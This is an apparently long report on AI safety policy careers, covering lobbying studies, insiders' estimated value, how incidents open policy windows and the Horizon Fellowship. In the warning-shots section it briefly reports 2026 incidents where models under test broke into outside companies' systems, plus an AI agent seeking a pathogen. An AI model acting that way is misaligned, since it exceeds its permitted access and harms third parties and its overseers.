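To measure influence, researchers have to look at what governments decided. The most ambitious attempt, *Lobbying and Policy Change* (Baumgartner, Berry and colleagues, 2009), followed 98 issues in Washington from 1999 to 2002 and drew on interviews with more than 300 people. To avoid the habit of studying only famous victories, the team asked lobbyists about the most recent federal issue they had worked on, so the sample includes obscure disputes over regulations and Medicare payments as well as major bills.

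About 60% of the campaigns failed to change policy, and resources explained less than 5% of the difference between success and failure. Part of the explanation is that spending by one side often prompts spending by the other. *Partners in Advocacy* (Mahoney and Baumgartner, 2014), which uses the same data, describes a fight over President Clinton's proposed Patients' Bill of Rights in which opponents reported $41 million in lobbying spending and supporters reported $20 million. The American Medical Association, one of the two biggest spenders in the data set, was on the side that spent less.

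Success was much more closely associated with having allies in government than with campaign money. Mahoney and Baumgartner found that the side supported by more high-level officials won 78% of the time, while the side with more contributions from political action committees, which collect and distribute campaign donations, won 50% of the time.

This is probably the best single statistic in favour of having insiders, but it doesn't mean that adding an official raises a campaign's chances from 50% to 78%. Mahoney and Baumgartner themselves argue that officials tend to pick likely winners. The team also didn't record when each advocate joined, so we can't tell from the data whether officials joined before or after the cause began to look promising. The high-level allies in the study were people like party leaders or White House officials who took a leading part in the fight, so the 78% is very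 weak evidence of what a fellow on a one-year placement could achieve.

The Progressive Policy Institute, a Washington think tank, sees the 98 cases as an argument for patience, because policy had changed on significantly more of the issues after four years than after two. On this reading, groups should make their case, look after their allies and be ready for rare opportunities. That seems reasonable, but waiting costs money, and four years is too short to show how long groups usually have to wait.

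Two studies of particular policy areas come closer to estimating a change in probability. *Policy Influence and Private Returns from Lobbying in the Energy Sector* (Kang, 2015) covers all federal energy legislation and energy-sector lobbying during the 2007–2008 Congress. Kang modelled companies as choosing how much to spend to change a policy's chances. The effect of spending on enactment was statistically significant but very small, yet the average return on the money was over 130%. Kang's slides on this research, *Lobbying for Power*, put the average net change in a policy's chances at 0.05 percentage points. The change is so small partly because competing interests cancel each other out.

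A tiny effect can yield a high return if the stakes are large. For a company, a 0.05 percentage point increase in the chance of a law worth $1 billion is worth $500,000. The case for AI safety careers in government relies on the same arithmetic, but the value of a safety policy is usually harder to estimate than the value of a law to a company.

The other study found a much larger effect. emLab, an environmental economics group at the University of California, Santa Barbara, estimates that lobbying cut the chances of the Waxman-Markey climate bill by 13 percentage points. Companies that expected to lose from the bill lobbied more effectively than those that expected to gain, and extra lobbying by either group had diminishing returns. The two results don't necessarily conflict, because the average energy policy in Kang's data presumably mattered far less than a bill to limit the whole country's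 emissions.

Lerner (2020), in *Informational Lobbying*, reviewed the literature on lobbying to find out whether it could work for altruistic ends. He was 85% confident that giving policymakers information can affect policy, and 70% confident that a dollar spent against a proposal does more than a dollar spent for one. He also thought, with less confidence, that lobbying works better on issues the public isn't paying attention to. He thought the evidence was considerably worse than in other areas of social science, and he knew of no controlled experiment on the question.

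If he is right about attention, the quiet months before a window may be a better time to persuade officials than the window itself. If he is also right that opposition is easier, people who want AI companies to accept costly duties have a harder job than the companies resisting those duties.

### What experienced staff add

Lobbyists work from outside, so research on congressional aides bears more directly on the value of a government post. Kao and Ji (2025), in *Puppetmasters or Pawns?*, used House payroll records from 2016 to 2022 to estimate how much personal staff contribute to legislation. Aides' names don't appear on the bills they write, so they looked at how offices' output changed when aides moved between them. If an aide moves from office A to office B, and just afterward B starts to produce more bills and A fewer, that aide was probably productive. The records covered about 15,000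 aides, of whom roughly 2,800 moved between offices.

Staff accounted for at least 40% of the difference between high-output and low-output offices in the number of bills they wrote. In one version of the analysis, the staff share was 49% for bills introduced, fell to between 20% and 25% for bills that got out of committee or passed the House, and rose to about 40% for bills that became law. The lower share at the middle stages makes sense because committees have their own staff and party leaders organise floor votes. An aide who wants to influence the wording of an AI bill should probably be in the office when it is first drafted, or work for the committee.

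The 40% describes a gap between offices and covers a whole staff, which averaged about 13 people, so the effect of one aide is far smaller. It also includes outside help that follows an aide between jobs. For example, if a lobbyist gives the same aide draft bills in two successive jobs, the method credits the aide. However, Kao and Ji may underestimate the effect of staff, because their main analysis credits the office with the work of anyone who never moved. They also mostly study the quantity of bills, and more bills need not mean better policy, although the share was still about 40% when they gave important bills more weight.

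Kao and Ji also estimated whose politics the bills reflected. On the main left-right divide, the bills mostly reflected the representative's politics. On issues that fit this divide poorly, staff accounted for about 80% of the differences between offices. An aide's own views may matter a good deal if AI safety stays out of the usual party conflict, but they will probably matter less if it becomes a party issue.

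The value of experience depends on whom the aide works for. *How Experienced Legislative Staff Contribute to Effective Lawmaking* (Crosson, Lorenz and colleagues, 2018) looked at House members' staff from 1994 to 2013. Members with more experienced staff advanced more legislation, and more significant legislation. But the benefit went mostly to committee chairs, who have the power to use good staff, and to the newest members, who know least themselves. Effective legislators may also attract experienced aides, in which case the aides deserve less of the credit.

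A 1995 change in House rules gives some protection against that problem. The House stopped letting certain groups of legislators use official resources for shared staff, so the leaders of those groups suddenly lost people they had relied on. According to LegBranch's *Losing staff can make you a less effective lawmaker*, those leaders became less effective by several measures. Republicans took control of the House the same year, which could also have made some of the leaders less effective, but the result held after the researchers accounted for party standing and positions of influence.

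These studies measure influence on legislative output, which goes further than measuring access but doesn't show whether staff influence the passage of a particular policy. Together they are strong evidence that staff matter, though they don't show that a newcomer with one cause would have close to the average effect.

### A rough estimate for one insider

Nobody has measured the value of placing one more person who cares about AI safety in government. One can at least list what would have to go right and multiply the chances:

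**Value = chance that a window opens during the person's tenure × chance that decision-makers consult the person's post × chance that a proposal is ready × change in the chance of adoption × share of the work nobody else would have done × chance that the policy lasts**

A hypothetical technical adviser takes a two-year government post and hopes for a law requiring outside testing of frontier models. All the numbers in this example are invented. There is a 0.4 chance that a policy window opens during her two years and, if it does, a 0.15 chance that the people deciding ask her office for advice. There is a 0.5 chance that somebody has a workable proposal by then. Her advice raises the chance of adoption by ten percentage points, but someone else in the job would have achieved half of that gain. If the law is adopted, there is a 0.5 chance that it lasts long enough to have its intended effect.

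0.4 × 0.15 × 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.00075

She therefore has about a 1 in 1,300 chance of causing a lasting law that the country would not otherwise have had. Multiplying this probability (0.00075) by the value of the law would give her value in money or lives.

The table changes one number at a time and holds the others fixed. The starting result is 75 chances in 100,000. The low and high values are also invented.

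| Factor | Starting value | Low value | Result per 100,000 | High value | Result per 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A window opens | 0.4 | 0.1 | 19 | 0.8 | 150 |
| Decision-makers consult the post | 0.15 | 0.03 | 15 | 0.6 | 300 |
| A proposal is ready | 0.5 | 0.2 | 30 | 0.9 | 135 |
| Change in the chance of adoption | 0.1 | 0.01 | 7.5 | 0.2 | 150 |
| Work nobody else would have done | 0.5 | 0.1 | 15 | 0.9 | 135 |
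| The policy lasts | 0.5 | 0.2 | 30 | 0.8 | 120 |

Doubling any factor doubles the result, but some factors have more room to rise. The chance that a proposal is ready can at most double, from 0.5 to 1, and people outside government can raise it by writing the proposal themselves. The chance that anyone consults the person in the post could rise more than sixfold. Someone choosing between two jobs may therefore learn the most by asking which office the minister or committee chair calls in an emergency.

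The estimate also depends on how long the insider stays. If the chance of a window is the same every year, a 0.4 chance over two years implies about 0.23 a year. Over five years the chance rises to about 0.72, which alone would raise the estimate from 75 to about 135 in 100,000. The average House aide in Kao and Ji's data stayed in Congress for slightly over two years and held a given job title for 1.3 years, so many people who enter government to wait for a window will leave before it opens.

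The 0.1 is probably the least well-supported number. All the lobbying on Waxman-Markey together moved the odds by 13 percentage points, so it is bold to credit one adviser with ten. One reason to expect a larger effect from her is that the figure applies only when a window is open, a proposal exists and somebody has asked for her advice, whereas Kang averaged over all sorts of energy bills. But replacing the ten points with Kang's 0.05 lowers the result to about one in 267,000.

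The factors also depend on each other. A large accident makes a window more likely, but it may also lead officials to consult dozens of experts, which makes each one easier to replace. People who use such formulas have to estimate each probability on the assumption that the earlier steps have happened, and they often forget to do so.

The whole estimate is much less certain than any one row. It ranges from about one in eight million, with every factor at its low value, to one in 16, with every factor at its high value, which is about half a million times larger. Neither extreme is likely, but an estimate with this range can't establish that a career is worthwhile. It is more useful for finding out which assumption two people disagree about.

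### Who would have done the work otherwise

The fifth factor, the share of the work nobody else would have done, deserves more attention than it usually gets. If the adviser turns down the post, the department will probably hire someone else. Her contribution is the difference between what she does and what that person would have done. The difference may be close to zero if the other person knows as much and has the same concerns, but it may be large if they have never thought about dangerous AI models.

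Colleagues can also cover for each other. Kao and Ji found that staff within an office were highly substitutable. By contrast, the contributions of the representative and the staff as a team combined more like multiplication than addition, so effective aides added most in the office of an effective representative. This fits Crosson and colleagues' finding about committee chairs. It also means that the best places are hard to get. Kao and Ji found very few swaps of aides that would leave both offices better off, which suggests that offices already match people quite well.

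An adviser who is easy to replace may still add value by taking the post, because the runner-up may then do something useful elsewhere. Some departments may also have so little technical expertise in AI that her colleagues couldn't do her work. An applicant can get some idea of how replaceable she would be by asking who held the post before and who else is on the shortlist.

The 0.1 in the example compares her advice with no advice, and the 0.5 then removes what others would have supplied. If the change in adoption is instead estimated relative to the runner-up, including the fifth factor would discount for replaceability twice.

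### Why fifty insiders are not worth fifty times one

Fifty insiders are worth less than fifty times as much as one, because they are all waiting for the same policy windows and a minister who has heard a point from one adviser gains less from hearing it again. If one insider is worth 0.00075, fifty are worth less than 0.0375 (about one chance in 27).

Suppose decision-makers need to hear the advice from only one insider, and each insider has an independent 0.15 chance of being asked. Adding insiders then raises the chance that at least one is asked, but doesn't change any other term in the formula.

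| Number of insiders | Chance that officials consult at least one | Value | Compared with one insider |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.15 | 0.00075 | 1 |
| 5 | 0.56 | 0.0028 | 3.7 times |
| 10 | 0.80 | 0.0040 | 5.4 times |
| 50 | almost 1 | 0.0050 | 6.7 times |

On these assumptions, fifty insiders are worth less than seven times as much as one, and the last forty add very little. The model is deliberately extreme. Real advisers know different things, and an official may need to hear an unfamiliar warning from several people before believing it. Mahoney and Baumgartner found that officials join causes that other prominent officials already support, so a second or third ally may sometimes be worth more than the first. A bill may also need both a White House adviser and a committee aide, so that either alone would achieve little. Fifty people with the same training in the same kind of job are more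 likely to duplicate each other's contributions.

Insiders can also lose their posts together. Suppose each of the fifty has an even chance of being gone before the window opens. If they leave for unrelated reasons, about 25 will remain, which is enough to keep the group's value at about 0.0049. If all fifty are political appointees of one president, a single election can remove them all. There is then an even chance that nobody is left, and the group's value falls to 0.0025. Spreading the same number of people across both parties, the career civil service and Congress would almost double that value.

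Even this overestimates the value of a group of appointees, because a new president who dismisses them may also cancel the orders they helped to write. That would lower the sixth factor at the same time as the first few.

### Government careers and very small probabilities

80,000 Hours, a charity that gives career advice, has for years recommended government work to people worried about AI. People who give this advice argue roughly that governments will make some of the most important decisions about advanced AI but employ few people who understand the technology, so someone who does may be hard to replace. They also argue that policy windows open without much warning, and that it is too late to apply for a job once a window has opened. Even if no window opens, they say, a few years in government teach people how decisions get made and give them contacts they can use later.

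The argument also relies on the stakes being high. Suppose the testing law would reduce the chance of a disaster that kills 100 million people by 0.1 percentage points. It would then save 100,000 lives on average, and the adviser's 0.00075 chance of causing the law to pass would be worth 75 lives, which few two-year jobs could match. Lerner makes a related case for lobbying, suggesting that funders could back a range of very valuable policies, knowing that most attempts will fail.

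Large enough stakes can justify almost anything. If the disaster would kill all eight billion people alive, the adviser's 75 lives become 6,000. Anyone who also counts future generations can make the number as large as they like. Even on the most pessimistic estimate, one in eight million, access then appears far more valuable than ordinary charity. The same method would recommend writing letters to the minister, or founding a religion that forbids dangerous AI, if someone multiplied even a tiny chance of success by a large enough number.

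Philosophers call this problem Pascal's mugging. In Nick Bostrom's version, a mugger who has forgotten his weapon asks Pascal for his wallet and promises to bring back far more money the next day. Pascal doesn't believe him, so the mugger keeps raising the promised reward until, by Pascal's own arithmetic, handing over the wallet is rational.

One in 1,300 is not nearly that small. People sensibly insure their homes against fires that are about as unlikely, so the adviser can't be dismissed just because she will probably fail. The objection is much stronger when applied to the source of the number. Her estimate rests on six guesses rather than the kind of records insurers have of fires, and if she likes the job she may guess high on all six.

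She should also allow for the chance that she makes things worse. An adviser might support a badly designed rule, or annoy a chairman who would otherwise have voted for a good one. Suppose there is a 60% chance that her advice raises the odds of a good policy by ten points and a 40% chance that it lowers them by ten. The average change is then two points rather than ten, and her value falls from 75 in 100,000 to 15 in 100,000. Larger stakes don't help, because they multiply the harm as well as the benefit.

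Corporate lobbying budgets offer another check on estimates of an insider's value. Lerner notes that the American market for new vehicles was worth nearly half a trillion dollars in 2019, while the car industry spent only $70 million on lobbying, or about 0.01% of that. Lobbying may be a great bargain that most people overlook, or companies may have found that extra lobbying soon stops paying off. Anyone who thinks a single adviser has large effects should have some idea why firms with billions at stake don't hire thousands more.

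Many practical choices don't depend on the size of the stakes. If the adviser is deciding between a committee job and an agency job as ways to get the same testing law, the law is worth the same either way, so she needs to know only which job gives her the better chance. She can learn a fair amount about that by talking to people who have held those jobs. The size of the stakes matters when she compares government work with something quite different, such as funding malaria nets, and her answer will then depend mostly on numbers that nobody can check.

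## How do incidents open policy windows, and when do they fail to?

The estimate of one adviser's value began with an invented 0.4 chance that a policy window would open during her two years in government. Many people who work on AI safety expect an accident to open such a window. Accidents can put a problem on the agenda within days. But the largest studies suggest accidents seldom change what politicians want, so the people in office at the time largely determine whether a law follows and what it does.

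### From an accident to a law

Kingdon used the term "focusing event" loosely, to cover disasters, powerful symbols and even politicians' personal experiences. In *During Disaster*, DeLeo, Taylor and colleagues (2021) prefer Birkland's narrower definition, which requires, among other things, that the event be sudden, affect a particular place or group, and become known to officials and the public at almost the same time. The timing matters because a company or agency that hears of an accident weeks before the public does can prepare its own account of the cause.

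The wreck of the *Exxon Valdez* went through all the usual steps. On 24 March 1989 the tanker ran aground off Alaska and spilled about 11 million gallons of crude oil, and pictures of dying seabirds soon filled the evening news. People argued over the cause. Much of the early coverage concerned the captain, who had been drinking. If he was to blame, the remedy was to dismiss him and test other crews for alcohol. Environmental groups pointed instead to the ship's single hull, the slow clean-up and the low limits on what oil companies had to pay, problems that would take legislation to fix. Congress already had proposals on oil spills but had failed to agree on them for more than a decade. DeLeo and colleagues note that the accident ended that deadlock. The president signed the Oil Pollution Act in August 1990, almost 17 months after the spill.

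Any of these steps can fail. In 1972, the economist Anthony Downs described how interest declines after the "alarmed discovery" of a problem, once people see what a solution would cost. Opponents can also promote many rival accounts of the problem, as they do after school shootings. Or Congress may pass a law that mainly gives existing programmes more money, so a new law doesn't prove that anyone learned from the event.

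Birkland's *After Disaster* (1997) compared earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents. After earthquakes, Congress heard from an organised community of seismologists and engineers who had proposals for limiting future damage. Hurricanes were at least as destructive, but no comparable group worked on them, and the discussion afterwards was mostly about relief for the victims. An event therefore needs organised people who can turn attention into a demand for policy change. Some of the earthquake specialists worked for federal agencies and others for universities, so the finding is clearer evidence for the value of being organised than for the value of holding a government post.

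According to DeLeo and colleagues, COVID-19 doesn't fit Birkland's definition well because experts had expected a pandemic and the disease spread over weeks to almost everywhere. It still took over Congress's agenda, but by early 2021 the researchers saw little sign of lessons that would help with the next similar hazard. Some harms from AI, such as job losses, could also be gradual.

### What legislatures do after mass shootings

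Mass shootings provide a much better test than famous disasters because they are sudden, their timing is close to random, and American states keep records of every gun bill, including those that fail. *The Impact of Mass Shootings on Gun Policy* (Luca, Malhotra and Poliquin, 2019) covers 20,409 gun bills from all fifty states between 1990 and 2014, of which 3,199 became law. It compares how legislation changed in states that had a mass shooting with how it changed over the same period in states that didn't.

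A mass shooting in a state raised the number of gun bills introduced there the following year by about 15%, or 2.4 bills in an average state. That is a large response to events that caused only 0.13% of American gun deaths. Luca and colleagues estimate, very roughly, that it would take 125 deaths in ordinary gun homicides to prompt as many bills as one death in a mass shooting. Media attention probably explains part of the difference. An extra hour of gun-related coverage on the evening news was associated with 13% more bills, but the deadliest shootings also get the most coverage, so the effects of coverage and death toll are hard to separate.

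The effect on laws depended on who controlled the legislature:

| Change in the year after a mass shooting | Republican legislature | Democratic legislature |
|---|---|---|
| Gun bills introduced | 48% more | 11% more (not significant) |
| Gun laws enacted | 32% more | 7% more (not significant) |
| Laws that loosen gun controls | 115% more | Fewer (not significant) |
| Laws that tighten gun controls | No significant effect | No significant effect |

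Where Republicans were in charge, the number of laws loosening gun controls more than doubled after a mass shooting, even though most people who demand action after a shooting want tighter controls. Many Republican legislators believe that armed citizens stop gunmen, so they could sincerely see a shooting as a reason to let more people carry guns.

The results on tightening are the least certain. The people Luca and colleagues hired to classify the laws often disagreed, so the analysis of whether laws tightened or loosened gun control covers only 37% of them. More laws tightening gun control passed under both parties after shootings with at least ten deaths, but very few cases support that result. Florida's Republican legislature tightened and then loosened gun laws after the 2018 school shooting in Parkland. Within a month it raised the minimum age for buying a rifle to 21, and the next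 year it allowed more teachers to carry guns.

*Are Politicians Responsive to Mass Shootings?* (Chen and Kappelman, 2025) used votes from 2011 to 2022 to place 14,585 state legislators on a scale from permissive to restrictive on gun policy. On average, legislators did not move along the scale after a mass shooting in their own district. Only 90 legislators in the sample were affected, but that was enough to show that an average shift of more than about 0.2 standard deviations was unlikely.

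Legislators don't necessarily feel free to respond to an incident. Chen and Kappelman interviewed five California legislators whose districts had experienced a mass shooting. One Republican recalled party leaders warning that every tweet about gun control would add a million dollars to the cost of defending the seat. Chen and Kappelman could not confirm the threat, but the legislator posted nothing about gun policy proposals for 181 days after the shooting.

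The two studies are consistent if a shooting changes which bills come up for a vote but not how members vote on them. A majority that already wanted looser gun laws would then have an occasion to pass them. If so, advocates gain more from having sympathetic people in office before a shooting than from trying to persuade the others after one.

These findings may not apply to AI. Both studies compare places with and without a shooting, so they can't detect a shift in opinion that happens everywhere at once. Gun policy is also among the most partisan issues in American politics, whereas many legislators have few existing positions on frontier models to abandon, so an AI accident might persuade more of them than a shooting does.

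### Disasters in 85 countries

Outside gun policy, the broadest test is *Exposure to natural hazard events unassociated with policy change* (Nohrstedt, Mazzoleni and colleagues, 2021). Under a United Nations agreement, governments scored their own progress from 1 to 5 on 22 disaster policies, such as early warning and public education. The paper compares scores from 2007–2011 with those from 2011–2015 in 85 countries, to see whether they rose more in countries that had unusually frequent or severe disasters in the first period, relative to their own history.

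Scores did not rise more in those countries. The relationship was very weak and, if anything, slightly negative, whether Nohrstedt and colleagues measured events, deaths, people affected or economic losses. Most governments reported some progress. Chile and Japan both had economic losses far above their long-term averages, but Chile reported the second-largest improvement of all 85 countries and Japan reported none.

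This is good evidence against the idea that a bad enough disaster produces reform by itself, but weaker evidence that disasters don't matter. Governments scored themselves, and the scores cover only part of what they do. Japan's score stayed the same after the 2011 tsunami and the Fukushima nuclear accident, for example, yet the country replaced its nuclear regulator in 2012. The method could also miss quick reforms. If a government had responded to a 2008 flood by 2010, its score would already be higher in the first period, so it would show less change afterwards. Because policy windows are short, quick reforms may be the ones that matter most here.

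In Uppsala University's *Natural hazard events and national risk reduction measures unconnected* (2021), Daniel Nohrstedt says that one factor in whether a disaster leads to policy change is the political crisis that follows the emergency, when people question decision-makers and their preparations. He and his colleagues cite earlier research on what matters at that stage, including how polarised the issue is, how advocates explain the event, and whether they have access to the places where officials make policy. Insider access may therefore matter, but their study doesn't show that it does because they didn't measure it.

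### Which disasters led to international agreements

The Option Space, a newsletter on AI and international coordination, compared four historical cases to see when a disaster leads countries to sign an agreement. It concluded that five conditions help: an existing institution with technical expertise, a clear cause, harm that crosses borders, governments with aligned interests, and a ready-to-use solution.

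| Event | Did harm cross borders? | Was the cause clear? | Existing body | International result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three Mile Island nuclear accident, 1979 | No | Yes | International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) | Voluntary safety reviews, no treaty |
| Discovery of the ozone hole, 1985 | Yes | Yes, after a decade of dispute | UN Environment Programme | Montreal Protocol, 1987 |
| Chernobyl nuclear accident, 1986 | Yes | Yes | IAEA | Two binding conventions within five months |
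| COVID-19 | Yes | No | World Health Organization | Pandemic Agreement, 2025, without the US or direct enforcement powers |

Comparing four cases can't establish which of five conditions matter, especially when whoever chose the conditions knew how each case ended. Chernobyl and Fukushima are the most useful pair because the same agency was available both times. Fukushima got the same maximum severity rating as Chernobyl but led only to a non-binding action plan. Cross-border harm probably explains much of the difference in outcome, but Chernobyl was also far worse.

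The content of the response to Chernobyl also makes its speed less impressive. The two conventions of 1986 required countries to warn each other of nuclear accidents and to help afterwards. A treaty on operating reactors safely came only in 1994.

The ozone case is the most informative about insiders. The Reagan administration generally opposed regulation but argued for a strong treaty, partly because the scientific evidence had convinced Secretary of State George Shultz. The Option Space also credits Mostafa Tolba, the head of the UN Environment Programme, with brokering the compromises. But DuPont, a major producer of the chemicals that damaged the ozone layer, had by then developed profitable substitutes and stopped opposing limits. Shultz might have achieved much less if the industry had still been fighting him, and frontier AI developers have no comparable substitute to sell.

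Chatham House, a London think tank, made a similar comparison in a March 2026 report on AI crises. The 2008 financial crisis hit all the major economies at once, in a field where central banks and finance ministries already had powers and trusted experts. Much stricter banking rules followed, though poorer countries had little say in them. The 2017 WannaCry cyberattack infected more than 200,000 computers within a day and cost Britain's National Health Service £92 million. Britain then centralised its response to cyberattacks, but little new international governance followed because no institution had jurisdiction. COVID-19 did far more damage than WannaCry, yet disputes over its origin and who was to blame made cooperation harder.

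According to Chatham House, policy windows close when attention shifts, the usual political constraints return, interest groups entrench themselves again, or another crisis begins. While a window is open, authority tends to concentrate in a few officials and technical experts who can bypass the usual vetoes. This makes access to them very valuable and access to anyone else less valuable than usual.

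An AI accident might meet few of these conditions. Investigators may struggle to tell whether the model, the company using it or a criminal was at fault. If the accident hurt either the United States or China more than the other, the less-harmed country might see an advantage in it. National AI safety institutes have some of the technical expertise, but none has the IAEA's standing to bring rival governments together.

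### The argument over warning shots

People in AI policy use "warning shot" to mean an event that makes an extreme future risk believable but is not itself a global catastrophe. They reason that politicians struggle to act on a danger that sounds like science fiction, and that an accident would make it concrete. According to *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026), many researchers expect that governments won't accept strict and costly rules until such an accident happens.

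In *Against Wake-Up Calls*, Leicht agrees that shocks can make new policies possible, but he argues that people who count on a shock rarely say what it would look like, and so prepare badly for it. They can also use the expected shock as an excuse. When someone points out that a proposal has no chance of passing, its supporters reply that it will pass after the wake-up call.

A usable shock may never come. If safeguards stop amateurs from misusing AI, the first attackers to get through may be a determined, well-funded group that does far more harm than a warning would. Jobs may disappear too gradually for any single month's losses to make the news. Leicht also thinks that near-misses hardly count as shocks, such as when a supplier becomes suspicious at the last minute and refuses to sell a pathogen to an AI agent.

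Near-misses can open policy windows. The Three Mile Island accident released very little radiation, but about 140,000 people left their homes and American regulators changed operator training and emergency planning. The United States largely escaped thalidomide, yet a newspaper story about that escape led to the drug amendments of 1962. In both cases, reporters could show how bad the full disaster would have been, because a reactor core had partly melted and thousands of babies abroad had severe birth defects. Reporters have much less evidence of this kind when an AI model fails a safety test.

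His point about late attribution is stronger. After a cyberattack on the power grid, power would return long before investigators learned how much AI had helped the attackers. By then, the government might have tightened security rules for power companies and done nothing about AI models. In Birkland's terms, the public would learn of the harm immediately but of AI's role too late. This problem was smaller in the 2026 incidents in which models under test broke into outside companies' systems, because the developers disclosed or confirmed those incidents.

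The first big shock could also come from something else, such as a deepfake of a senior official that causes a stock market panic. Officials would then call experts on media or finance. If the shock were a wave of job losses, they would call unions and employers. In either case, years of building contacts on biological weapons would be of little use. Leicht recommends forming alliances with such groups beforehand and investing more in tracing harms back to AI.

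He also suspects that the first shock matters most, because politicians then take positions they are reluctant to change. The evidence is mixed. DeLeo and colleagues cite O'Donovan (2017), who found that policy windows tend to open after accumulated experience rather than one-off events. After Three Mile Island, the American nuclear industry set up an institute to inspect its own plants, which became the model for a worldwide association after Chernobyl. But Nohrstedt and colleagues found no more reform in countries where disasters had become more frequent. Repeated incidents may help mainly when people respond to each one by building something, such as an inspection institute.

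People may also get used to incidents. *Focusing Events, Agenda Setting, and Narrative Numbing* uses the phrase "narrative numbing" in connection with COVID-19, which came with a flood of information, misinformation and political conflict. No study has measured such numbing for AI, but regulators could accidentally encourage it. According to The Future Society's *Serious AI Incident Prevention & Preparedness*, 36 experts who met in London in December 2025 to discuss serious AI incidents worried that a narrow definition of "incident" would miss early warnings, while a broad one would produce too much noise. As a compromise, they suggested making reports of severe incidents compulsory and reports of near-misses voluntary.

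### Writing the proposal before the crisis

Both sides of the argument over warning shots favour preparation. In *The Pre-Positioning Problem*, the blogger gabsherm argues that the content of crisis legislation depends almost entirely on which proposals are already written and which people officials already trust. For example, the 2022 law requiring operators of critical infrastructure to report cyberattacks drew heavily on recommendations from a commission set up by Congress, published nine months before the SolarWinds hack came to light in December 2020. Congress passed the Patriot Act within weeks of the attacks of 11 September 2001, and the act included surveillance powers that officials had wanted for some time.

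A third example, the bank bailout of 2008, is less clear-cut, because having a draft let the Treasury make the first proposal but didn't settle the outcome. gabsherm writes that the Treasury's three-page proposal set the terms of the negotiation. But the House of Representatives rejected the first bill, and the one that passed four days later ran to hundreds of pages. The Treasury then used much of the money to buy shares in banks, although it had requested the money to buy bad mortgage assets.

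Government insiders produced the proposals in all three cases, as gabsherm acknowledges. This is only weak evidence for having people in government beforehand, because the examples all come from laws that passed. Outsiders can copy part of the method by getting to know legislative staff over several years and circulating proposals short enough to start a negotiation, as the essay suggests. Gun-control campaigners may be doing something similar. Christopher Poliquin, who worked on the mass-shooting study with Luca, told UCLA Anderson Review that he expects them to have specific policies ready whenever the issue makes news.

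Chatham House recommends preparing "off-the-shelf" drafts of international agreements before a crisis. The United States had a complete draft for phasing down hydrofluorocarbons, a group of greenhouse gases, years before countries adopted the Kigali Amendment in 2016. Nobody can predict what an AI crisis will involve, so a draft should come in separate parts that negotiators can combine to suit the event. Governments could also pass emergency powers in advance that would take effect only under defined conditions and remain subject to the courts.

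Mengesha proposes a way to prepare for a disaster without first agreeing on how likely it is. A public authority would publish scenarios, and AI companies, cloud providers and government agencies would each file a plan describing what would make them act and what they would do. An executive who thinks an escaped model is very unlikely can still say who would shut it down. The authority could compare the plans and find, for instance, that two companies were each relying on the other to act first.

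The difficulty, as Mengesha points out, is that companies benefit from keeping their options open. He suggests rewarding good plans with access to public computing power or government contracts, and making companies forfeit a bond if they don't act as promised. Those incentives would probably require a law, so the registry may itself depend on a policy window. It would also need well-chosen thresholds, because repeated false alarms would damage its credibility.

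### Hasty laws and accusations of exploitation

A crisis leaves less time to find out whether a ready proposal is a bad one. Nohrstedt and colleagues warn that the pressure to "do something" gives politicians a reason to pass hasty or disproportionate measures. The Patriot Act was ready quickly, but Americans have argued ever since about whether its surveillance powers went too far. As a sensible precaution, Congress set many of those powers to expire at the end of 2005 unless it renewed them. An expiry date creates a scheduled window for revisiting a decision made in a panic, and gives opponents time to prepare for it too.

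Governments may also prepare for a repeat of the last accident. Leicht compares this to the Maginot Line, the French fortifications that the German army went around in 1940. A government that responded to a deepfake scandal with strict rules on labelling videos might think it had dealt with AI, and be slower to act on models that help people make weapons.

Supporters of a new law can also provoke their opponents. As American states passed new gun restrictions, more than 400 cities and towns in 20 states adopted resolutions against enforcing them, according to UCLA Anderson Review. They were reacting to the laws themselves, but advocates' behavior after a tragedy can add to the hostility. One Democrat whom Chen and Kappelman interviewed spoke of the need to "use the moment" to give the victims' deaths meaning. A grieving family might find that comforting, or think a politician was taking advantage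 of them.

AI safety advocates are particularly open to this charge if they have said they want an accident. The Option Space quotes John Sherman, formerly of the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, as saying, "I hope something bad happens, and it's undeniable that AI caused it." He presumably meant a small harm that would prevent a larger one, but his opponents would be unlikely to read it that way after an accident that killed people. Advocates who had published their proposal well before the accident, and had argued for it on other grounds, could at least show that they hadn't devised it to exploit the deaths.

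## What did insiders achieve in the window that ChatGPT opened?

The release of ChatGPT in November 2022 opened a policy window without a disaster, because people who had only read about AI could now try it. In April 2023, officials showed President Biden how the chatbot worked, along with an AI-generated picture of his dog and deepfake videos of himself (Landers and Barr 2023, *How Obama helped President Biden draft the AI executive order*). By the end of 2025, the United States, Britain, the European Union, California and New York had adopted rules for frontier models or set up bodies to test them. People worried about AI safety held posts in government or had access to it in most of these places, though they influenced some decisions much more than others.

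### How they got in

The best-known route into Washington was the Horizon Fellowship. Remco Zwetsloot started it in 2022, after recruiting staff for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank at Georgetown University. He had met many technical people who wanted to work on policy but were risky to hire because they had no policy experience. He explained the fellowship in The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I.?* (2023). Fellows get about ten weeks of part-time training and then talk to offices that might host them. If both sides agree, the Horizon Institute for Public Service pays the fellow to work there for a year or two. Most fellows had a base salary of $105,000, well below what AI companies pay.

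Horizon has placed more than 80 fellows since 2022, mostly in AI and biotechnology, and plans to place 35 more in 2026, according to its job advert for a *Senior Program Associate*. Many went to think tanks. Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence* (2025) reported nine in Republican congressional offices, six in Democratic ones, and others at the White House and the Defense and Commerce Departments. Fifteen fellows is only about one for every 36 members of Congress, but some held very useful positions. In autumn 2023, the three senators helping majority leader Chuck Schumer with AI legislation each had a Horizon fellow working on AI or biosecurity.

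About the first $3 million came from Open Philanthropy, a foundation financed mainly by Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. It has close ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and considers an AI catastrophe one of the gravest dangers. The couple's other foundation, Good Ventures, gave $11.8 million in 2023. Grantable's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, a summary of tax filings, also lists about $17 million from three charities that pass on money for other donors, so the public can't easily tell who gave it.

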